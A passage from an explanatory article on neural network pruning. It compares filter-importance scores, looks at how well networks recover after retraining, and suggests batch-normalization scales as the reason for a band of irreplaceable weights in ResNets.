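The damage predicted final accuracy well after light pruning, but often not after heavy pruning. When all three layers were halved at once, the correlation was only −0.14. Feng and colleagues also blame the difficulty of the task, because the correlation weakened on harder images and in wider or deeper versions of the network. Both the amount of pruning and the difficulty of the task may contribute. An experimenter could separate them by removing only a few percent of the filters from a large network and repeating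 the comparison.

#### A case where the oracle helped

Molchanov and colleagues (2019) found in one experiment that the choice of which filters to prune can greatly affect accuracy after retraining. They pruned a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 ten filters at a time while training it further, and used ten seeds per method. With about 35% of the prunable filters left, accuracy was 89.7% for the oracle, 89.8% for the Taylor score, 71.5% for random choice and 62.0% for weight size.

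This seems to contradict Feng and colleagues, but they removed fixed shares of filters, while in the ResNet20 experiment each method could also decide how many filters to leave in each layer. Molchanov and colleagues also trained networks with the resulting layer widths from scratch. These networks reached 88.3% accuracy with the oracle's widths and 77.9% with the random ones, so more than half of the oracle's advantage over random choice remained without any of the original filters. Much of that advantage apparently came from choosing good layer widths rather than from identifying irreplaceable filters.

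*Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning* (2026) describes pruning a model of atoms and molecules down to 128 channels. The estimated importance of these channels before and after retraining had a rank correlation of 0.81, and 14 of the top 16 stayed in the top 16. Retraining therefore left the roles of the surviving channels largely intact, but this provides little evidence about whether the network could have replaced them.

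Measuring directly whether a unit is irreplaceable requires retraining the network. Feng and colleagues found that the retraining can be shortened, because accuracy after a tenth of it correlated strongly with accuracy after all of it. They also note that oracle-style scores still outperform weight size when engineers prune a network without retraining it, as one would expect of scores that measure importance in the network as it stands.

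### Individual weights that retraining couldn't replace

Chen and colleagues measured both quantities in 2026, though for individual weights instead of units. For importance, they measured how much the largest tenth of the weights overlapped with the most damaging tenth. The overlap was about 25% at most on their two standard image datasets but 42% in a LeNet trained on charts of futures prices, so it depends on the network and the images.

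Chen and colleagues used retraining to test whether networks can make up for the weights they lose. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 never recovered from losing the largest tenth of their weights, so the researchers divided that tenth into narrower bands and removed one band at a time. The networks recovered almost fully from losing any band except one near the top 0.1%. That band contains so few weights that lost capacity is unlikely to explain the lasting damage.

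The learned scales of batch normalization may be a simpler explanation for the band. Common software also stores them as "weights". They start at 1, while convolution weights are usually a few hundredths, so a ranking of all stored weights by size would put the scales near the top. ResNet-18 has 4,800 of these scales, about 0.04% of its weights, and ResNet-50 has 26,560, about 0.11%.

If Chen and colleagues included the batch normalization scales in their ranking, zeroing a scale and keeping it at zero would permanently disable a whole feature map. Zeroing all the scales would stop information about the image from reaching the output, and training the other weights could not restore it. Accuracy would stay at chance, as it did in both ResNets after the largest tenth of the weights were removed. This would also explain why LeNet, which has no batch normalization, stayed above chance after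 the same removal. Repeating the experiment with only convolutional and fully connected weights in the ranking would test this explanation.
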